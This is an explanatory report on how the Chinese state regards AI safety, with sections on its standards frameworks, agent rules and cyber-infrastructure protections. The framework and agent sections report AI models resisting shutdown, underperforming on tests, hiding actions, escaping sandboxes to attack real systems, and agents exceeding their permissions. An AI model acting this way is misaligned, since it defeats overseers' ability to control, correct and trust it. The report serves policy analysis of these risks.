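# Chinese government attitudes to AI safety, and whether Chinese AI firms would follow state limits on risk

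## The Chinese state, its AI firms and the meaning of a risk limit

China and the United States are home to most of the companies that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Xi Jinping, who leads the Chinese Communist Party and the state, has told Donald Trump that AI must stay under human control. His government has also dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and suspects that calls for a slowdown are an attempt to hold China back, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. These mixed signals make it hard to predict what China would do about a dangerous AI system. The response would depend partly on whether officials wrote a rule and partly on whether companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba followed it.

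A risk limit is a rule that prohibits or sets conditions on the training, release, export or use of an AI system because of the harm it could do. Chinese regulators already impose some, mostly on what chatbots may produce. They describe nearly all of these limits with the word *anquan*, which English speakers tend to misread because it can mean either "safety" or "security".

### One word for safety and security

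In English, safety usually means protection from any harm, including unintended harm, while security implies an adversary. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) associates safety with aviation and nuclear plants, and security with airports and nations. Chinese speakers use anquan (安全) for both. The word appears in the Chinese terms for workplace safety, cybersecurity and national security, and in the name of the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service.

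Official texts stretch the meaning of anquan further, to cover the stability of Party rule. A standard for generative AI that regulators released in March 2025 requires developers to guard against 31 anquan risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, top the list. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped to draft the standard, checks whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The translators' note to *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that an earlier draft deals with some cybersecurity problems but mainly with content the Party objects to, from pornography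 and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

So a reader who sees "AI safety" in a translated Chinese document may think of rogue AI when the drafters meant banned content. Alex Colville, who wrote the China Media Project analysis, thinks Western researchers have made this mistake. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI anquan, and some outside observers welcomed it as a sign of agreement about catastrophic risk. Ten of the seventeen also contributed to the standard with the 31 risks, and Colville infers that the signatories probably understood the pledge in the Party's sense, with political security first. The overlap doesn't settle the question, because a company can have catastrophes in mind when it signs one text and censorship in mind when it helps draft another.

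The Chinese state's concern about AI risk extends beyond censorship. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, accept that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change. But they also find that the state's standards writers, in the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, give real attention to biological and chemical weapons and to loss of control (an AI system acting outside human direction when people cannot readily correct or stop it). They add that an AI system beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control too. This gives even a leader who cares only about regime survival a reason to fear such a system.

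The most reliable way to interpret a Chinese statement about anquan is to look at the harm it describes and the remedy it proposes. The term can cover both a test of whether a model gives forbidden political answers and an emergency switch for an AI system that is out of control.

### Who writes the rules, and what each body wants

Ministries and agencies issue nearly all of China's AI regulations. But Sheehan says in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the real power lies with the Party, which runs commissions above the ministries and committees inside them. He warns that outsiders can't see the bureaucratic rivalries clearly and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

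The Party leadership wants both growth and control, and it has divided responsibility for them among senior officials. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the commission on cyberspace, which deals with information control and online security. Ding Xuexiang, who also sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, chairs the commission on science and technology and oversees economic planning. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says Xi made this division deliberately, balancing his senior colleagues against one another and giving none of them the whole AI portfolio.

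The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content, data and public-facing AI. It is the office of Cai's commission, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Its first concern has been to stop chatbots and recommendation algorithms from undermining the controls on online content. Sheehan observes that over roughly the past two years it has also taken an interest in psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works out much of the detail under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* treats TC260's documents as the CAC's way of keeping its influence while holding back from new binding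 law.

Other parts of the government promote growth. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, leads the programme for spreading AI through the economy. After ChatGPT exposed a gap with the United States, the leadership apparently also asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries, though Beijing never announced this role. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wants AI in factories and products. It also co-signs the regulations of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and its institutes do much of the technical work behind them. In May 2026 the three bodies jointly issued opinions on AI agents, which Trivium China, a research firm, said followed the usual formula of faster development alongside stronger security. That combination was to be expected given the signatories' different priorities.

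The Ministry of Science and Technology funds large research projects and advises the leadership on where the science is heading. It led China's first national AI plan in 2017 but has played a smaller part in domestic regulation since a reorganisation in 2023.

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) controls technology exports, so it would probably handle a rule against sending a model abroad, although Asia Society judges that the NDRC can step in when a case involves strategic technology. The Ministry of State Security looks for espionage and foreign attacks, and helps test for cyber vulnerabilities. Its work partly overlaps with that of the police ministry, which protects critical information infrastructure, the legal term for networks whose failure would endanger national security or the public.

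Local governments mostly want investment. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how provinces and cities competed to become national AI hubs after the 2017 plan by building research parks and offering generous subsidies. A city that has paid to attract an AI company stands to lose money and prestige if a national rule slows that company down.

None of the Chinese institutions described here is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous. Asia Society finds that China's technical institutes can test models but lack authority over them, while the ministries with authority lack the specialists. It finds much the same gap in Washington. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in early 2025, is a network of existing institutions and does no testing of its own, though foreigners sometimes mistake it for a national safety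 institute.

### The developers and their open weights

Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 large language models in China. Eight companies come up often in discussions of frontier risk, and they differ in ownership and in how they distribute their models.

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. A developer that keeps them private offers access through its own servers, where it can watch for abuse, block requests and withdraw the product. If it instead publishes the weights, a practice known as open weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

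| Company | Ownership | Stock market | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder in control; state and corporate minority investors | Private; plans to list in Shanghai | Open |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi models) | Backers include Alibaba, Tencent and China Mobile | Private; has filed in Hong Kong | Open |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (GLM models) | Public shareholders | Hong Kong | Mostly open |
| MiniMax | Public shareholders | Hong Kong | Mostly open |
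| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Public shareholders | New York and Hong Kong | Mixed |
| Tencent (Hunyuan models) | Public shareholders | Hong Kong | Mixed |
| ByteDance (Doubao models) | Founders, staff and private investors | Private | Mostly closed |
| Huawei (Pangu models, AI chips) | Employees, through a shareholding scheme | Private | Mixed |

The state may own little of a company it prizes, as DeepSeek shows. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held nearly 90 per cent before he took outside money in 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that most investors in this first round put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, while a government-backed AI fund, which had at one point planned to lead the round, bought a direct stake for about $150 million. The fund was the only outside investor to keep voting rights, according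 to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

The state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom joined in a second round. Registry records in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* show that the investment vehicle for that round holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, and that China Mobile supplied about 7.7 per cent of the vehicle's money. China Mobile's indirect stake in DeepSeek is therefore a little over one per cent.

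Stakes of this size don't let Beijing run DeepSeek, though they may help officials know more about what it is doing. State entities also took board seats in some technology companies during the regulatory crackdown of 2020 to 2022. A stock market listing gives officials another way to influence a company. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that Moonshot had to move its legal home from an offshore structure to mainland China before it could file for its share sale. The timetable for the sale still depends on regulators.

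Open weights are central to the business of several of these companies. Moonshot published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over a share of the revenue if they host Kimi on their clouds. Liang promised his investors that DeepSeek would keep developing open-source technology. Xi supports the practice too, and *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes an analysis of his "open AI strategy". A ban on publishing weights would therefore conflict with both the companies' plans and Xi's policy.

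Huawei matters more for its chips than for its models. DeepSeek still relies on the American company Nvidia for its most complex training but is moving more of the work to Huawei hardware, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. If Beijing wanted to restrict training, it could direct a domestic supplier more easily than a foreign one.

### Five kinds of limit

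Whether China would accept limits on AI is too broad a question to answer, because limits apply at different stages of a model's development and use, and burden some companies more than others. Most limits that governments have tried or proposed fall into five kinds.

Content limits restrict what a model may produce. Developers comply by filtering training data and testing the model's answers, so the restriction can become part of the weights and remain when another company runs the model. Colville asked a DeepSeek model hosted by an outside company about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and it returned a template about the government's work for ethnic cultures that named no programmes. One question is a small test, and a skilled user can retrain an open model to answer differently.

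Deployment limits control who may offer or use a system, and for what purpose. One example is China's filing requirement, which makes companies register public chatbots with the CAC before launch. Another is a rule on whether a bank or power company may let an AI agent act on its network. These limits apply to services inside China, so they do not cover a copy of the same model on a server in another country.

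A limit on releasing or exporting model weights would stop a company from publishing a model or sending it abroad. The limit has to apply before publication, because no one can recall the files afterwards. It would affect DeepSeek and Moonshot much more than ByteDance.

A capability limit applies when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. For example, if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into the control systems of a power grid, its developer would have to add safeguards, restrict access or withhold it. Such a rule needs reliable tests, an agreed threshold and an official who can act on the results. Asia Society finds that Beijing lacks such an official.

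Training limits, which apply earliest, include permits for large training runs, caps on their size and outright pauses. Regulators usually measure size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. China's existing requirements for training data are not training limits in this sense, because they govern what goes into a model, not its scale or ability. A training limit would keep a company from reaching a capability at all, so it is the hardest kind of limit to persuade a government to accept if it thinks it is behind in AI.

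### Would the state set a limit, and would firms obey it?

Whether the state would set a given kind of limit depends on what the leaders fear, what they think China would lose by it, and which body drafts it. Whether firms would obey it is a separate question, which depends on how likely they are to be caught, the penalty, and what they would give up by complying.

Whether the Chinese government wants a limit and whether companies would follow it are separate questions. Beijing may be able to enforce a pause in training but never want one, or it may adopt a strict rule that companies quietly work around. Obeying one kind of limit also doesn't mean a company will obey another. A developer loses very little if its chatbot refuses to discuss Taiwan, but it could lose its place in the market if it cancels a training run.

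Firms also help shape the rules they must follow. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that required all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could have met. Scholars published objections, the search company Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was less strict. Alibaba and Huawei later contributed to the AI Safety Governance Framework. If compliance is high, that may be partly because companies had already helped make the rules easier to follow.

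Strict wording is also weak evidence that a limit will be enforced. The final generative AI standard contains much more detailed demands than the draft, for instance on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. In its translators' note to the final version of *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter demands while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and replace their models so fast.

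## What official documents say about dangerous AI

The standards committee TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each edition is a long list of AI risks, from false answers to the loss of human control, with advice on preventing them. Sheehan and Singer treat the second edition as a guide to how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers think about AI risk. It's a weaker guide to what the leadership would enforce, because companies have no legal duty to follow any of the three editions.

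### How the warning about loss of control grew

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warns in a single sentence that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans". This warning comes last in the framework's list of risks, under ethics, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and childbirth. The framework's first remedy for ethical risks is to filter training data and check outputs, which might help with a biased model but would do little about one that was copying itself.

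TC260 gave more practical advice about people misusing AI. It warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It said developers should therefore keep sensitive data from those fields out of their training sets and get better at tracing what their systems end up doing.

Version 2.0, released in September 2025, made the loss-of-control scenario more dramatic. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the scenario now begins with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI system would gather resources, replicate itself and seek power. Version 2.0 also added a governing principle called "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later linked this principle to threats to human survival and to the possibility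 of "AI breaking loose".

Version 2.0 also proposes more remedies. According to Geopolitechs, the technical measures include kill switches, and the document makes more than 30 recommendations for the different stages of a system's life, such as keeping a way to roll a model back to an earlier version.

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The preface says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build something better still, possibly with less human involvement each time. The preface calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control. In 2024, TC260 described loss of control as something for the future, but it now treats one process that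 could lead to it as already under way.

Version 3.0 also reclassifies such behaviour, listing departures from expected behaviour among the basic safety flaws of models, close to hallucination. TC260 writes that a model pursuing a goal may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A box beside this entry gives examples from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of an isolated environment and attacked real systems. TC260 names no model or company, but the last example closely resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging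 Face, a website that hosts AI models.

These examples are good evidence that the drafters follow international research on AI safety and take it seriously enough to repeat it in an official text. Because the drafters rely on what others have reported, the examples don't show that Chinese regulators could detect the same behaviour themselves.

In the framework's 2024 principles, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By 2026 it had added risks to human survival and development. It had also called for research into agreed international norms on "catastrophic risks" from AI, which the 2024 principles don't mention.

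### Innovation first, and export controls as a danger

The same set of principles in 3.0 calls the innovative development of AI the "first priority" and describes preventing risk as both the "starting point" and the end goal. It doesn't make clear what an official should do when the two conflict. TC260 comes closest to an answer when it says that timely control of risks will better support innovation, which makes safety sound like a means to development. But 1.0 also gave priority to innovation, so the wording in 3.0 doesn't show that Beijing has recently demoted safety.

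Version 3.0 also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk. TC260 accuses unnamed countries of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. It made almost the same complaint in 2024, but without mentioning services. A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews calls the clause the most notable in the document, though it's less new than the commentary suggests.

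The framework covers chip shortages as well as models resisting shutdown because both are matters of *anquan*, a word that means "safety" and "security". If an American official proposed chip restrictions to make AI safer, a Chinese official could cite the framework and reply that the restrictions are themselves an AI safety risk.

The catalogue also covers ideological security, cognitive warfare, damage to cultural diversity and pressure on carbon targets, according to OhmyNews. Its commentary concludes that Americans worry about technology escaping human control, while the Chinese government worries about it escaping the order of state and society. This contrast seems too simple, because much of 3.0 deals with models that escape from the people testing them, and the commentary itself accepts that 3.0 contains all the catastrophic risks that Americans discuss.

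TC260 is fairly even-handed about open weights. It criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can't easily audit them, but it also says that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that nobody can repair every copy at once. In a state television interview about the new framework, reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter went further, saying that 3.0 draws "red lines" by listing prohibited conduct in the download and use of open models. He also described the framework as guidance and not a mandatory law, so a company that crossed one of these lines would break the law only if another rule covered the same conduct.

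### Grades of risk and a personnel system for agents

According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, TC260 introduced principles for grading risks in version 2.0. In 3.0, TC260 says to consider where people use a system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. The precautions should then match the grade. OhmyNews describes the appendix on grading as a scale of five levels, with more detailed rules to follow for each industry.

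Under this approach, the same model could get a low risk grade as a writing assistant and a high one in a hospital or power station. That is sensible for most of the risks in the catalogue, since a false answer does more harm in a hospital. It works less well for the danger in the preface, because a model that is improving itself inside a laboratory may have no customers and not be used in any industry. Such a model would look harmless on two of the three criteria and dangerous only on its level of intelligence.

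Another appendix covers AI agents, and OhmyNews compares it to the way an employer manages staff. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person must approve high-risk operations. When an agent's job ends, the operator withdraws its credentials and shuts down any processes still running.

These precautions are useful against an agent that misunderstands its task or that an attacker has hijacked. An agent with no access to the payment system can't easily empty the company's account. But the precautions depend on the agent staying within its permissions, and some of the models in TC260's own examples exploited flaws in their test environments to get out. The operator of such an agent would also need strong isolation and a reliable way to turn it off.

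### What each text requires of companies

| Text | Stage | Legal force | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | Guidance | One sentence on AI that seeks power |
| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Guidance | A sudden leap in intelligence; a new principle on preventing loss of control |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Guidance | Self-acceleration; reported cases of models resisting shutdown |
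| Opinions on AI agents | May 2026 | Policy document | "Operational loss of control" |
| Agent safety standard | In drafting, September 2026 | Mandatory once in force | Still to be settled |
| General AI law | Under research, August 2026 | Binding if passed | Still to be settled |

Version 3.0 of the framework is not mandatory, but companies still have reasons to follow it. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, explains that it "serves as a benchmark", which regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. A company that ignores it therefore risks an unfavourable judgment from its regulator later. Wen adds that firms that adopt the recommendations may win more trust from users.

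Companies also helped write the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice on the state news agency's website, describes a joint effort by specialist bodies, research institutes and businesses. OhmyNews reports that 26 organisations took part.

Regulators would struggle to check compliance with some of the advice. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio broadcaster's website, Wang Zhiwei, an official from the CAC's technical support centre, concedes that testing has gaps. He says China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for how well a model's guardrails work. Another of the experts involved, Li Yangchun, describes a system where companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot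 checks. If the tests for guardrails are missing, all three have less evidence to base their checks on.

The joint opinions on AI agents of 8 May 2026 are closer to regulation. They name "operational loss of control" as a risk. They say developers should get better at spotting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from the damage, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. CNA describes these as requirements. Mondaq's legal commentary, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, more cautiously calls the opinions a policy document that shows where regulation is heading. Such a document tells developers what officials expect but does not normally carry penalties of its own.

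"Operational loss of control" is also a much more ordinary problem than the one in the framework's preface. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026), a Hong Kong report on agent safety, describes agents that earlier in the year changed system permissions in the middle of the night, diverted servers to mine cryptocurrency without telling the engineers, and emptied the personal mailbox of a head of safety. People could correct all of these afterwards. The abilities that the May opinions call for, especially blocking an agent quickly, would also help in a more serious case, but the opinions seem to have been written with businesses and their customers in mind.

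By mid-September 2026, Chinese officials had begun to draft a mandatory standard for agent safety, which would change the legal position. Brian Tse, the founder of the research group Concordia AI, told CNA that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Its value will depend on what it requires. Companies could easily meet a requirement to give each agent an identity and keep logs. It would be much harder for them to prove that they can interrupt an agent that is trying to avoid interruption, and no developer anywhere has a fully convincing way to do this.

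A general AI law is further off because China is still researching it. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, said at a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which draws on the same Reuters reporting as CNA. His remark gives reason to expect more work on the subject, but it isn't clear from it whether the law would cover frontier models.

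### What Xi and his officials have said

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi told the authorities to pay close attention to both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI, and said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to the Straits Times. Intrinsic and derivative risks are two of the categories in TC260's framework, so Xi and the standards committee were evidently using the same terms. Two months later, TC260 included the same demand for permanent human control in its principle on preventing loss of control.

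Xi's statements carry more political weight than anything from a standards committee, and officials can cite them to justify a strict rule or a budget for testing. But they are so general that someone who wants a pause in training and someone who wants an off switch on every factory robot could both claim to be carrying out his instruction.

Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, was more specific on 1 September. According to CNA, Wang called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (sealed environments for testing software safely), get around safety boundaries and attack real production systems outside. Two weeks later, TC260 published its examples of models doing these things.

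Wang's concern applies to Chinese models as well as American ones. In August, researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute. Moonshot had already published the model's weights. State security officials have nonetheless directed their public warnings at American models, which they see as a danger to Chinese infrastructure.

The foreign ministry used the framework in its response to the American debate that September. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed "fearmongering", then called the next day for prompt safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" and pointed to version 3.0 as part of China's work on the problem. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes him as saying that Beijing wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". Guidelines from October 2026 pair that phrase with warnings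 against overinvestment, which concern wasted money more than dangerous models.

### Is the concern sincere?

Tse thinks that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. Much in the documents supports him. The passages on loss of control have become longer and more concrete each year, and they now describe behaviour that researchers have observed. TC260 chose to include a box on models that sabotage their own shutdown. Tse's organisation had also reported on recursive self-improvement at the Shanghai conference in July. According to HK01, this was one of four new challenges the organisation found while monitoring 47 frontier models worldwide. Chinese specialists were therefore already discussing the subject before TC260 put it in the preface.

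But his claim is about experts, and experts wrote the framework. All of them could fear loss of control while the Party leadership regarded it as a distant problem. Xi's remarks in Shanghai are only limited evidence against this, because they committed him to very little.

A sceptic would point out that the catalogue is long, and that if a committee lists every risk anyone has raised, the inclusion of any one risk is weak evidence of how much the committee cares about it. The sceptic could add that the gravest dangers appear in the texts with the least legal force. China's binding rules on AI deal mostly with content and data, while the worry about self-improving AI appears in the preface to a voluntary document, which recommends vigilance in response. Such a document is also useful to diplomats. Guo cited it the day after its release, shortly before a planned meeting between Xi and Trump.

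The timing of version 3.0 is weak evidence for the diplomatic explanation, because TC260 has released every version during the annual cybersecurity week in September. A text written to impress foreigners also would not need so much detail about training data and software components. The point about legal force is harder to answer.

The two readings lead to different expectations. If officials are worried enough to act, the mandatory agent standard will probably require developers to show that they can shut an agent down, and include tests for models that hide their abilities. Regulators will probably also fill the gaps in testing that Wang Zhiwei described and seek an explanation from Moonshot about the problem with Kimi K3, even though a foreign institute found it. If the framework is mostly a catalogue of risks, the next edition will be longer and more alarming, but binding rules will remain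 limited to content, personal data and the permissions of agents in everyday use.

The evidence of sincere concern is currently strongest for AI agents. Officials went from a general principle in September 2025 to a joint policy in May 2026 and then began work on a mandatory standard, which is quick for a government that has otherwise held back from new binding rules on AI. They have not made similar progress on rules for training frontier models. The most plausible explanation is that the specialists are worried about both, but the leadership has so far been willing to regulate only agents, whose risks also make AI harder to sell to businesses.

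### No point at which development must stop

The principles in versions 1.0 and 3.0 don't set a threshold for stopping, which would need to specify a dangerous ability, a test for it and an obligation to halt when the test detects it. TC260 comes closest when it promises to guard the "safety bottom line" and take timely measures against threats to human survival. It also calls for a system of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. It doesn't say which findings would trigger an emergency response, or whether the response could include ending training.

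OhmyNews describes the framework's five grades of risk without mentioning any that would halt development. Even if the highest grade did advise a halt, the framework is voluntary, so a company could lawfully carry on. The May opinions cover stopping an agent that misbehaves, not stopping work on the model behind it. The draft export controls of October 2026 mention capability thresholds, but those concern what may leave the country.

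CNA contrasts the Chinese approach with Western proposals to slow or pause work on the most capable models until better safeguards exist. Beijing has instead spent 2026 pushing AI into every industry. Officials can hold up a product without any written threshold, as they showed in 2023, when companies delayed public launches of their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. But neither the framework's principles nor the May opinions specify when a developer must stop training a model.

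## Protecting critical systems from AI-enabled attacks

Cyberattack is probably the severe AI risk most likely to make Beijing act, though the government's response may do little to limit AI models. Chinese officials can worry about a foreign hacker using an obedient AI system to black out a city even if they think runaway AI is science fiction. Governments have feared hackers for decades, and AI makes hacking faster and cheaper. Much of the damage from an attack would fall on the Chinese state itself, since state-owned companies run the power grid, the big banks and the telecom networks. If the attacker is foreign, officials can also respond without blaming a Chinese developer.

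### Chen Yixin's warning

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the CAC. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report, calls it the most detailed account so far of how Beijing sees the security risks of AI, and the one from the most senior official.

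Chen lists six risks, which 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reprints in Chinese. The first is to political security, and he accuses hostile forces of using deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict. The second is cyberattacks. The others are espionage and data leaks, foreign control of key technologies, strain on law and public order, and changes in warfare.

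Chen cites two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase in which AI is used for both cyberattack and defence. He writes that some countries and organisations can now find software flaws in bulk and carry out complex hacking tasks automatically. Attackers therefore need less skill and money than before, which he considers a serious danger to China's critical information infrastructure.

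Chen's argument is about what the models can do. He doesn't claim that anyone has used either one against China, as Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Western intelligence agencies have made a similar argument. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier models could change cyber operations within months. Martin adds that reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, but nobody has yet observed a proportionate rise in attacks.

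OpenAI presents its model as a tool for defenders, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview for them, starting on 7 May. Restricting access makes misuse less likely, but it looks less reassuring to the Chinese government, because an American company decides which defenders get the tool.

None of Chen's six risks is an AI system escaping human control. The closest is his point that automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility. The omission may partly reflect his job, which is to look for hostile actors. The day after his article appeared, the CAC published version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which includes examples of models resisting shutdown. Chen's ministry, which has more power than the CAC to investigate people, was worried about threats from foreigners instead.

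Specialists interpret the article differently. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times that Beijing sees AI safety in terms of rivalry and won't give up political security for an international agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution reads it more as a call by Chen for China to move faster in using AI to find its own weaknesses and defend itself, according to *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima, 2026).

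Chen's remedies fit both readings. His first is Party leadership over AI, including control of the internet and data, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he also wants stronger security reviews, a platform for monitoring AI risks, and more research on chips and software. He calls for faster work on laws covering AI research and development as well as use. Such laws could in principle limit training, but he doesn't propose that. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, notes that he didn't mention the calls from Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development.

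He is more specific about the products that Chinese people use, complaining that some users put sensitive information into foreign AI services and that open-source agents such as the popular "lobster" can let an outsider take over a device. Dima reports that MIIT had already warned in July about security risks in some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Chinese companies may also be leaking secrets. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of passing its users' requests to Claude, some containing Chinese military surveillance images and confidential material from Chinese technology firms. If that is true, telling people to avoid foreign AI products would not have protected these users, who thought they were using a Chinese one.

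### What infrastructure operators must do

China's infrastructure rules place duties on the organisations that run important networks, but not on the developer of a model that someone else uses in an attack.

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, sets basic requirements for operators of critical information infrastructure. They must appoint a security team, vet the people in key posts, keep backups, and prepare and rehearse an emergency plan. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 raised the penalties. If an operator's failure to protect its infrastructure causes that infrastructure to lose its main functions, regulators can fine the operator up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and the managers responsible up to 1 million yuan each. The fine on managers probably gets more attention at a national grid company, for which 10 million yuan is a small sum.

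The amendments also added a provision on AI. 新华社's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency, presents it as bringing AI into China's cybersecurity legislation. But the provision mostly commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring, and it doesn't set a test that a dangerous model would have to pass.

Under the 2021 regulations on critical information infrastructure, regulators in sectors such as energy, finance and transport decide which systems count as critical and notify their operators. The operators must test their security at least once a year and fix any problems they find. Any product they want to buy that could affect national security must first pass a security review, which officials could use to stop a power company from buying a foreign AI system.

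The regulations also forbid anyone to probe critical infrastructure for flaws without permission. A Chinese AI company therefore needs authorisation from the operator or the authorities before it uses an AI agent to look for flaws in the national grid, even if it intends to help protect the grid.

The reporting deadlines come from measures on cybersecurity incidents that the CAC brought into force on 1 November 2025. They apply to incidents above a set level of seriousness.

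| Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | Sector regulator and police | 1 hour |
| Sector regulator, if the incident is major | CAC and the Ministry of Public Security | 30 minutes after it receives the report |
| Central Party and government departments | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours |
| Other network operators | Provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours |
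| Any of these operators | The body that took the first report | Final report within 30 days of dealing with the incident |

Suppose a regional power company discovers that an AI agent has broken into its network and is interfering with the systems that balance supply and demand. The company must start its emergency plan at once, which would normally mean isolating the affected machines and switching to backups or manual control. It must also judge how serious the incident is, because that determines whether the deadlines apply.

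If they do, the company has an hour to tell the energy regulator and the police. It must report the affected systems, the type and seriousness of the incident, the harm so far, its response, and what it knows about the cause and the attacker. Engineers may have little idea after an hour whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent, so the measures let the company send the basic facts first and add the rest later. It must preserve the evidence in the meantime.

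For a major incident, the energy regulator then has half an hour to inform the CAC and the police ministry, so the central authorities should know within about 90 minutes. Once the company has dealt with the intrusion, it has 30 days to explain the causes, the damage, who was responsible and what it will change. The measures provide for more lenient treatment of operators that took reasonable precautions and reported on time, and harsher treatment of those that hid an incident.

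These steps are the same whether or not the attacker used AI. If the intruder had hijacked the company's own AI agent, the company would also need to cut off the agent's access. The joint opinions of May 2026 tell developers to build in a way to do this.

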